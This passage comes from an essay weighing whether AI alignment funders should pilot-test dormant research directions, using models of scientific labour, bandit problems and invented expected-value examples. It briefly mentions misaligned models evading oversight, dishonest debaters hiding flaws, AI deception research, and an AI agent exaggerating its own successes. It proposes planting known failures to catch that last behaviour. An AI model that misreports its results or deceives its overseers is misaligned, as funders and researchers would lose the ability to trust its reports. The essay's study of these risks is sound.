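where p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and k sets how quickly extra people help. Each person adds less than the one before. If N people are available, the best number to put on the X-ray method is

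n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ is for X-rays and p₂ for model-building. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 chemists, p₁ is 60%, p₂ is 20% and k is 0.05. The formula puts 61 chemists on X-rays and 39 on model-building, which gives the community a 74% chance of success. If all 100 used X-rays, the chance would be 60%. The hundredth person on X-rays adds only 0.02 percentage points, whereas the first model-builder adds about one point. In a field of 20 chemists the formula gives 21, so everyone should use X-rays. Small fields have less reason to spread out.

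Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which keeps the algebra short but makes dividing the work look better than it often is. If the methods in the example succeed or fail independently, and a second success adds nothing, the best split is 68 to 32 and the chance of success is 65%. The gain from dividing the work falls from nearly 15 percentage points to about 5.

The shape of the returns matters even more for a dormant direction, because it starts with almost nobody working on it. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If such a method needs 40 people to reach its full potential, four people would achieve less than 3% of that potential under his formula, compared with 18% under the earlier one. For a direction that needs a critical mass, funding a proper team or nothing is therefore better than making a small grant.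 Theoretical alignment work seems closer to the kind that doesn't need a critical mass. Shard theory, for example, started with two people.

### Who chooses the neglected method

Most scientists choose their own projects, so Kitcher asks whether self-interest could divide them well among methods. If chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it, a method becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded. In the example, nobody gains by switching once 85 chemists use X-rays and 15 build models. The community's chance of success is then 70%, below the best possible but well above 60%.

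Self-interest works less well when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. A researcher who switches to it alone can't achieve enough to make the move worthwhile, so everyone may stay where they are. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. A funder could do much the same by paying several people to start together.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argues that the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, divides scientists efficiently between projects when a second success would add little for society. In his model, if scientists were instead rewarded for how much they raised their own project's chance of success, too many would choose the weaker project, whose success would often only duplicate the stronger one's. The priority rule sends more of them to the stronger project.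 Someone may still work on a neglected idea, but only if its prospects are good enough to attract them.

These results depend on scientists knowing a great deal about one another. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists who could see only colleagues within a certain distance. When that distance was about 24 units, enough to see everyone, they divided themselves well between an easy and a hard project. At 12 units or less, most wrongly chose the easy project, and below 7 units nobody chose the hard one. A scientist who sees few of the people already on the easy project overestimates how much one more person would add. Muldoon and Weisberg think giving credit for being first would make this worse.

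Disagreement about the projects' difficulty also led too many scientists to choose the easy project in a group of 500, and too many to choose the hard one in a group of 50. An alignment funder therefore can't assume that self-interest leaves too few people on neglected directions. Lists of who is working on what, such as the yearly shallow reviews, would help funders and researchers check whether it does.

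Researchers also have little reason to repeat old work, because credit goes to whoever was first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) argues that Strevens's defence of this custom depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. Testing an abandoned method on current models often means repeating old work, so a funder may have to pay for it even when researchers agree it would be useful.

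### When everyone sees the same bad result

Researchers can also drop a good option because of bad luck. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists choosing between an old method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old method's success rate but not the new one's. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Scientists who give up on the new method stop producing evidence about it, so if they all give up, they will never discover their mistake.

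Groups in which everyone saw every result agreed faster but were right less often than groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. If a method's true success rate is 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 trials will contain fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. In a fully connected group, a few such batches can lead everyone to abandon the method at once.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this holds only for a small range of settings. With ten scientists, the advantage of limited contact was less than two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, only about 5% of batches would contain fewer than 500 successes. Larger groups also gained less from limited contact. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the fully connected group was right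 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparsely connected group was right 100% of the time but took 1,977 rounds.

Limited contact between researchers helps when there are few of them, little data and not much difference between the options. Many dormant alignment directions probably fit that description, but Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows how well such models match real communities. They suggest a better remedy is to have some researchers keep testing the less promising option. A funder can pay for this and still ask for every result to be public. This support should eventually end, because what keeps a field diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works, as Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*

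The best-known historical example of Zollman's effect, the case of stomach ulcers, is also doubtful. Zollman later blamed Eddy Palmer's flawed study for the long neglect of the bacterial theory of ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. Earlier studies had blamed the wrong bacteria and could not be replicated, while treatments that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Palmer's study was therefore probably not the main cause of the lull. Funders studying other dormant directions may likewise find that no single bad experiment caused the lull.

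### Bandits that change while nobody plays

The scientists in Zollman's model face a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. A player who always picks the option that looks best may never find a better one, but trying another means giving up the payoff expected from the one that looks best.

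*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) describes the classic bandit problem, in which an option stays the same until someone plays it again. If future rewards count for less by a fixed proportion each round, the best strategy is to give each option a number, called the Gittins index, that depends only on that option, and always play the option with the highest index.

For example, suppose that an untested direction has a 10% chance of being good. If it is good, it will produce results worth 10 units every year, and otherwise it will produce nothing. One year of work will show which. The expected value of the first year's results is 1 unit. The Gittins index is the guaranteed yearly value that would be equally attractive. If each year's results count for 90% as much as the previous year's, the index is about 5.3. The funder should therefore try the direction before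 a safe one worth 5 units a year, because it can switch to the safe one if the trial fails. If each year's results count for only half as much as the previous year's, the index falls to about 1.8 and the safe direction is better.

A research direction's prospects can change while it is dormant. Physicists working on something else revived Prout's hypothesis, and video game sales funded the chips that neural networks needed. Prospects can also get worse, as people forget skills, old code stops running or a rival method solves the same problem. In the late 1980s, Peter Whittle introduced a version of the allocation problem in which options can change even when they receive no funding, and called these options restless. This version is much harder to solve than one in which unfunded options stay the same. Niño-Mora reports a proof that it is computationally intractable in general, even when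 every change is predictable.

Whittle proposed an approximate solution. For each option, he calculates how large a subsidy for resting it would make resting as good as working on it. A player who can work on M options at once then chooses the M with the highest subsidies. Whittle conjectured that this comes close to the best strategy when there are very many options. But alignment has only dozens of directions, and nobody knows the probabilities needed for the calculation.

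Estimating the harm from leaving a direction dormant for a year is still useful. Waiting does little harm if a company is about to release the tool that the direction needs, but it could do a lot of harm if the last people who understand the direction are about to leave.

### What a pilot test is worth

All the figures in the following example of a pilot test are invented. A direction has a 2% chance of now being feasible. A full programme would cost $10 million and would be worth $200 million if the direction is feasible, but nothing if it is not. Funding it outright has an expected value of

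0.02 × $200 million − $10 million = −$6 million

A $200,000 pilot test has an 80% chance of a positive result if the direction is feasible (its sensitivity) and a 10% chance if it is not (its false-positive rate). The funder pays for the full programme only if the test is positive.

| Direction | Test result | Probability | Gain or loss, before the cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Positive | 1.6% | +$190 million |
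| Feasible | Negative | 0.4% | 0 |
| Not feasible | Positive | 9.8% | −$10 million |
| Not feasible | Negative | 88.2% | 0 |

The feasible cases contribute $3.04 million on average, the false positives cost $0.98 million, and the test costs $0.2 million, so the expected gain is $1.86 million. Even after a positive result, the direction has only a 14% chance of being feasible, but that is high enough to make the full programme worth funding.

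The value of the test depends heavily on its false-positive rate, because the direction is infeasible in 98% of cases. If that rate is above about 29%, the test is not worth buying. Sensitivity matters less, since the test would still be worth buying if its sensitivity were only 32%. Nobody will know these rates exactly for a new test, but researchers could estimate them by trying it on methods already known to work or fail.

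With the other figures unchanged, the best decision depends on the starting probability. Below about 0.8%, the funder should do nothing. Between 0.8% and 19%, it should pay for the test. Above 19%, it should fund the programme without testing first, because the test would reject too many good directions. A direction can therefore deserve a test at a much lower probability than it needs to deserve a programme, which is the practical reason for separating pursuit from acceptance.

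A negative result lowers the probability from 2% to about 0.45%, which is too low to justify a second test of the same kind. But if progress elsewhere adds 0.1 percentage points a year, the probability will pass 0.8% again in a little over three years, and the funder should then reconsider the direction.

### How the objections change the sum

Nobody can put a reliable price on success in alignment research, so the $200 million is the weakest number in the example. Muldoon and Weisberg raise a similar problem about the 2%. A method either can work or it can't, so any figure in between expresses how much people are willing to bet. The funder can still calculate how much success must be worth to justify each option. The test is worth buying if success is worth more than about $84 million, while funding the programme outright requires $500 million. Judging whether success is worth more than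 a threshold may be easier than naming an exact value. The funder also needs to find the lowest probability that justifies the test, because at 0.5% instead of 2% the test loses $0.4 million on average.

If a funder can't judge whether the value is above the threshold, it could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers set a minimum standard and chance decides among the proposals that meet it. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies* (2018) mentions at least three funders that had begun using partial lotteries for riskier research, and predicts that applicants will spend less time on proposals when meeting the standard gives them only a chance of funding. The time saved matters most for small grants, where writing the application can be a large part of the work.

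Reviving a dormant direction is worth less when an active direction might solve the same problem, and less still when the two tend to succeed together. Suppose the active direction has a 40% chance of solving the problem, independently of the dormant one, and a second solution adds nothing. A success in the dormant direction is then worth $120 million on average, and the expected gain from the test falls from $1.9 million to $0.6 million. The revival adds nothing if the dormant direction can work only when the active one does, but it keeps most of its value if the dormant direction would work mainly when the active one fails. A funder should therefore prefer dormant directions that rest on different assumptions from the active ones.

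Correlation also affects how many tests to fund. If ten directions need the same missing tool, they will probably become feasible together, much as papers on one topic tend to awaken together. The funder should then test one first, because the result will be informative about the other nine.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that an invisible hand cannot fully explain how a community achieves a good division of labour, because institutions also matter. Kitcher notes that the difficulty of retraining can also prevent a good division. Suppose that every dollar spent on the dormant direction also takes researchers away from other work worth $1.50 beyond their pay. The full programme then costs $25 million and the test $500,000, and the expected result changes from a gain of $1.9 million to a loss of about $0.15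 million. Halving the false-positive rate to 5% would restore a gain of about $1.1 million. When skilled people are scarce, it is therefore worth spending more on a test that gives fewer false positives. The objection is weaker if the pilot employs someone who would not otherwise be doing alignment research.

Short timelines reduce the value of any research that takes years. Kitcher finds a similar effect when a field chooses between two theories. Dividing the field can settle which theory is right, but it takes longer than having everyone develop the favourite. Suppose the theories have a 60% and a 40% chance of being true, and the true one has an 80% chance of overcoming its problems if enough people work on it. Dividing the field is then better only if settling the question is worth more than a quarter as much as having had everyone on the right theory from the start, which it may not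 be if people need to act soon.

In the pilot example, suppose results take four years to arrive, and each year there is some chance that they will come too late to be useful. Suppose also that the funder could wait three years before testing, and that progress elsewhere would raise the chance of feasibility from 2% to 6% in that time.

| Chance each year that results become useless | Expected value of testing now | Expected value of waiting three years |
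|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.9 million | $8.0 million |
| 10% | $0.8 million | $3.4 million |
| 30% | −$0.6 million | $0.2 million |

Waiting is better in every row because the chance of feasibility triples from 2%, but the value of waiting falls by 97% from the top row to the bottom row. If the chance stayed at 2%, waiting would only lose time. Testing now stops being worthwhile when the yearly risk reaches about 20%.

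The length of the programme matters as much as the timeline. If AI agents could do the same work in one year instead of four, testing now would have an expected value of $0.9 million even at a yearly risk of 30%. A funder who expects AI to advance quickly should favour dormant directions that can produce a useful result within months, and be much more reluctant to revive those that first need a decade of theory.

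## How alignment funders can test and support dormant directions

Alignment funders have far more money than they had when impact measures and agent theory went dormant. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A $200,000 pilot test would take less than 0.02% of that 2026 total. Whether anyone funds one depends on which proposals funders ask for and how they choose among them.

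### What funders supported in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research, in grants of roughly $50,000 to $5 million. The staff named 21 research areas. They starred their favourites and put a dagger on three areas where proposals would face a high bar. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide for applicants, explains the choices. Older directions fared very differently:

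| Older direction | Its place in the 2025 call |
|---|---|
| Debate | Part of a starred area, tests of whether misaligned models could get round oversight |
| Probes | Eligible if researchers compare them with strong baselines |
| Sparse autoencoders | Eligible, with a preference for substantially different techniques |
| Theory of agency | High bar |
| Architectures designed to be transparent | High bar |
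| Impact measures, quantilisers, formal verification | No area of their own |

Open Philanthropy wrote that agency theory and transparent architectures had each shown "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It added that its staff might be unable to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, and that its 21 research areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. Evaluators' inexperience can block funding as effectively as poor tractability, but of the two, only poor tractability is a reason to doubt a direction.

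The third topic marked with a dagger was new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent AI. For these, Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three or six months, which in rare cases could include a small pilot project. These grants came closest to funding pilot tests, but they were meant for entirely new agendas, so an old idea would have had trouble qualifying.

Little more than a year later, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, a non-profit with a strong interest in theory. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution started in June 2026 and announced the $160 million grant in July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on hiring and computing needs, and the rest includes a small budget for grants to others. Resolution lists debate and agent foundations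 among the areas it is excited about, but its first research divisions will cover only some of those areas.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately looked for overlooked work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes its focus as areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". One of these areas, described in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, covers formal guarantees and impossibility results for methods of supervising AI. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also invited proposals on questions it had not listed. The institute received over 800 applications, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27 million. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. The institute had promised another round for summer 2026,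 but according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely this year.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000 each, is closing. Grants of that size are about right for a pilot test, though the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the fund recently gave only about $3 million a year in total. *Closing the LTFF* points out that the fund had few counterparts in 2017, whereas several other funders now run large, similar programmes. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, and promises to fund projects early and quickly and to tolerate failure. A pilot test of an old idea would fit that description, though the new fund's main aim is to help the field absorb more money.

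Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academics, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates $20 million for 2026. Its main call offered grants of up to $5 million. A separate interpretability programme, described in its *Request for Proposals* (2026), offered $300,000 to $1 million for new ways of detecting and reducing deception by AI models. Researchers could apply with an improved probe, but not with a plan to extract chemical knowledge from a model.

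AI companies also influence the choice of topics. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's alignment researchers suggest work that AI developers would find useful. Their suggestions include probes and using AI to help supervise AI, but the main headings don't include formal verification or agent theory. The researchers call the list a "tasting menu", so leaving out a topic doesn't mean they reject it. Still, older directions seem to do best with funders and companies when they meet a current need, and no funder discussed here describes a programme specifically for abandoned directions.

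### Neglect as a reason to fund

AE Studio, a software consultancy listed under neglected approaches in the 2025 field review, thinks funders and researchers should seek out overlooked ideas. It argues that people have properly explored only a small part of the vast range of possible alignment research. The popular directions may be local maxima, which small changes cannot improve even though something much better exists elsewhere. AE Studio therefore wants "many shots on goal". Its ten examples of overlooked ideas include provably safe architectures and training AI on signals from people's brains.

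If ten ideas each have an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The same calculation applies to popular ideas with those chances, so it isn't a reason to favor dormant ones.

Neglect matters mainly because of diminishing returns. Suppose the value of one more researcher is proportional to a direction's chance of success divided by the number of people already working on it. A direction with a 30% chance and 300 people is then as good a choice as one with a 0.3% chance and three people. A direction with a 0.01% chance would be a worse choice than either, even if only one person were working on it. Neglect may also be a sign of low promise, if capable people tried the idea and left.

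AE Studio acknowledges that provably safe architectures might sacrifice too much performance to compete, and says this is "precisely why" they deserve more attention. That follows only if more work would reduce the performance loss; if it wouldn't, the loss is a good reason to neglect them.

Neglect may also be too common to help a funder choose. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) writes that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because Coefficient Giving, where he works, and other funders receive no promising applications for them. If he is right, ideas are usually neglected because too few people are available to pursue them, rather than because of prejudice against them. It seems right to weigh neglectedness together with importance and tractability, as Coefficient Giving's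 grantmakers do according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of placements with them.

### Tools for different kinds of lull

The best tool depends on why the work stopped.

| Reason for the lull | Suitable tools | Poor use of money |
|---|---|---|
| Missing software, data or computing power | List of events that would reopen the file, then a pilot test | Repeating the old work before anything changes |
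| A faulty step in the argument | Prize or short grant for a way round it | A larger version of the old experiment |
| Researchers left for other topics | Write-up and upkeep, then a pilot test | A call for proposals that nobody can answer |
| Companies absorbed the idea | Small grant for the part they left out | Competing with the companies |
| Work continued in private | Grant for writing it up | A new team |
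| Reason still unclear after interviews | Partial lottery for pilot tests | A full programme |

**Pilot tests** have the best record, though it includes only a few cases. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes was a single, well-chosen test that helped change a team's priorities. Google's cold fusion project cost far more and settled less, because the researchers could not reliably create the conditions that supporters said were necessary.

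UK AISI explains that in some debates honesty can be intractably harder than deception. For instance, a dishonest debater might give a very long argument with a flaw that the honest debater can't locate. A pilot could test this obstacle by having one model hide an error in arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and measuring how much computation another model needs to find it. Debate would look more practical if the computation needed grew only in proportion to the argument's length, but a funder could stop after the pilot if it soon exceeded any realistic budget.

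Funders can commission write-ups of why work on a research direction stopped at little cost. The evidence that they help is indirect but encouraging, since language models predicted the results of AI experiments much better when they could read earlier results from the same setting. A useful write-up would include the best result, the failed attempts, the code and what would change the author's mind. Former researchers may defend their decision to leave, so the funder should also pay someone who disagrees with them to comment.

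Funders have not made it easy to propose such write-ups. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy put critical discussions of existing agendas under "conceptual clarity", one of the three areas it encouraged applicants to avoid if they had another option. It did ask interpretability researchers to investigate why current techniques fail, but as an optional extra.

**Upkeep** means keeping the code, data and expertise usable. CIFAR's long support for Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known example, though neural networks would probably have returned without it. AI agents can now do much of the work of updating old code, so expertise is most at risk. If each expert on a direction has a 20% chance each year of becoming permanently unavailable, a direction with five experts has a 14% chance of having none left after five years, and a direction with two has a 45% chance. Upkeep is therefore most valuable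 for directions that very few people understand.

**A list of events that would justify reconsidering a dormant direction** takes a few hours to write. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind named conditions for returning to sparse autoencoders, but nobody seems to have measured whether such lists lead funders to reconsider directions at the right time. For impact measures, one entry would have been a version of the penalty that doesn't need the best achievable score for every goal. Overman and Bayati supplied that in 2026, so funders should now reconsider impact measures. Somebody also has to check the list each year and estimate how likely each event is. Money for that kind of forecasting may be getting scarcer. Coefficient Giving is winding down its Forecasting Fund, according to an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting.

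**Partial lotteries** suit proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank. In its first round, UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and chose 60 after expert review. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were poor at separating good applications from slightly better ones, so AISI might have lost little by drawing lots among the proposals that met its standard.

A lottery would also show whether the money made a difference. Say a funder has 40 dormant directions that look equally promising and funds 20 at random. Three years later, six of the funded directions and one of the others have produced a useful result. If funding had no effect, a gap at least that large in favour of the funded group would occur by chance about 5% of the time. That is decent evidence, of a kind funders almost never have. But few funders could find 40 such directions at once, so they might have to combine lotteries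 from several years or work together.

**Prizes** work best when success is easy to check, as with a proof that a computer can verify. The 2012 ImageNet contest gave neural networks a public victory that critics found hard to dismiss, but such contests don't pay researchers' salaries during the years of work beforehand. AE Studio planned small prizes for neglected ideas, in what it described as a contest for ideas, not implementation. Such a contest could uncover some forgotten work, but it wouldn't relieve the shortage of people to carry it out.

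### Whether AI agents make retesting cheap

An AI agent that could repeat an old experiment on a current model would make most pilot tests much cheaper. Resolution, which is betting heavily on automated research, argues that this is becoming possible. It says coding agents, which have improved rapidly since late 2025, can now run experiments automatically.

Research also takes judgement about which experiments to run and which theorems to prove. Resolution says models don't yet have this judgement to the same degree as the best human researchers. It expects its early automation to look like ordinary coding with agents, where people and models take turns, rather than a system that works alone.

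Retesting an old alignment idea should take less judgement than new research, because somebody has already described the method. But for many of these ideas, a person would first have to decide what to measure, such as which side effects count as large, and a cheap AI agent would save little of that work.

Resolution argues that theory will probably help, because a false result then has to get past both a proof and an experiment. It also suggests having a model from a different family check each model's work. It still describes timely success at automation as uncertain, because language models make mistakes that are hard to catch when the work depends on judgement.

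A test's accuracy matters much more to a funder than its price. In the earlier pilot-test example, cutting the cost from $200,000 to $20,000 would add $180,000 to the expected gain. But if the cheaper test also raised the false-positive rate from 10% to 30%, the funder would lose $1.96 million on programmes that should never have started. An agent that exaggerates its successes could easily cause a loss that large.

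Funders can measure this rate by including old methods that are known to fail among the ones they want to test, without telling the agent which are which. Twenty known failures would be a reasonable start. If the agent reported success on two of them, the best estimate of the rate would be 10%. A true rate of 30% would be unlikely, because it would produce two or fewer false successes only about 4% of the time. The known failures should be obscure or slightly altered, because the agent may remember the published results.

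### Microscope AI

The main obstacle to microscope AI is that nobody can read a model's knowledge accurately enough to use it without running the model. A pilot could test whether researchers can do this under easy conditions. They would train 20 small models on simulated chemistry, each with one invented rule about when a reaction speeds up. A team that doesn't know the rules would study the models' activations and write down what it finds. A second team would get only the training data and look for the rules with ordinary statistics.

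The comparison is essential because if ordinary statistics found as many rules, looking inside the model would have added nothing. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy required interpretability projects to compare their methods with the strongest alternatives that don't look inside the model. The pilot would pass if the interpretability team found at least 12 of the 20 rules, found at least five more than the other team, and reported no more than three false rules.

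If AI agents do most of the training and analysis, this test might take four months and cost $200,000. A failure would be more informative than a success, because a method that can't find one planted rule in a small model is unlikely to extract unknown chemistry from a large one. If the method succeeds, the next step would be a real scientific model and a laboratory experiment.

A reasonable forecast is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, an independent laboratory will publish an experiment confirming a scientific claim that researchers first obtained from a model's activations and that no earlier publication had made. Tools for reading activations are improving quickly, but the requirement for independent confirmation leaves little time.

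A funder should pay for the pilot now and wait for its result before considering a larger programme. Companies have little commercial reason to run this test, so the grant has a fair chance of funding work that would not otherwise happen. Even a confirmed discovery would not show that people could get most of an advanced model's benefits without deploying it.

### Agent theory

Agent theory lost its main institution when MIRI closed its team, but its more serious problem is that it hasn't been connected to trained systems. The cheapest first step would be to fund two former team members for a month each to write up the definitions they tried for what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and how each one failed. This would cost about $40,000 and give the funder a record of the work and a set of test cases for new definitions.

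A pilot could then use proof-writing models to screen new definitions, and test whether any that pass predict how real agents behave. Open Philanthropy likewise preferred agency proposals that had some connection to experiments.

One suitable experiment comes from open-source game theory, another of Resolution's interests, which studies agents that can read each other's programs. Researchers could set up 400 pairs of language-model agents that can read each other's instructions and must choose whether to cooperate. They would use the new definition to predict each pair's choices, and have an ordinary language model predict them from the same instructions. The definition would pass if its predictions were right at least 10 percentage points more often than the model's, a gap that chance would rarely produce with 400 pairs.

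The language model will probably win. Supporters could fairly reply that the theory is about much more capable systems, so a loss would count against its usefulness today more than against its mathematics. But without a test like this, a funder can't tell whether the theory is making progress or just adding definitions.

The forecast is an 8% chance that, by the end of 2028, two groups with no author in common will each publish a test in which a definition from agent theory predicts trained agents' choices better than a current language model does. A revival of activity is much more likely, because Resolution has money and is interested in the area. More papers on agent theory would therefore be weak evidence that it was succeeding.

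A funder should pay for the write-up now and ask Resolution whether it plans to run something like the pilot. If so, another grant would add little. If not, $250,000 for six months' work by two or three people would be reasonable. The funder should wait to support a long programme until a definition has passed the predictive test.

### The case against funding dormant work

The best objection to funding dormant directions is that alignment research is no longer short of money. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If a grantmaker needs 20 hours to assess either a $200,000 pilot or a $20 million grant to a strong organisation, the pilot takes 100 times as much staff time per dollar. Each researcher working on an old idea is also unavailable for an active one, and advanced AI may arrive before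 a revived direction produces anything. Funders could also wait if AI agents will soon make retesting old ideas almost free.

The objection is strong enough that most dormant directions should get no funding, but it is weaker against a small budget that a funder lets someone else spend. Five million dollars, half a percent of Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026, would pay for 25 pilots at $200,000 each. With the invented error rates and 2% chance of feasibility from the earlier example, these pilots would produce on average 0.4 true positives and about 2.5 false positives.

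Retesting each positive result with a method prone to different errors would leave, on average, about 0.3 correct results and 0.25 false ones. Including the $10 million programmes that follow, the average cost would be about $11 million, for a little over a one in four chance of finding at least one feasible direction. That would be worthwhile if a feasible direction were worth more than about $35 million. This calculation assumes that the 25 directions are independent.

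Pilots also don't need the researchers who are hardest to replace. Resolution wants experienced researchers, does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and worries that it may reduce opportunities for them. Repeating an old experiment would suit these less experienced researchers, with advice from someone who used to work on that direction.

Waiting for better AI agents makes sense when a pilot mostly involves running code and nothing urgent depends on the result. Funders have less reason to delay interviews and write-ups, because former researchers forget details and lose files. A funder who expects automated tests to be cheap in 2028 therefore has a good reason to pay for these records now.
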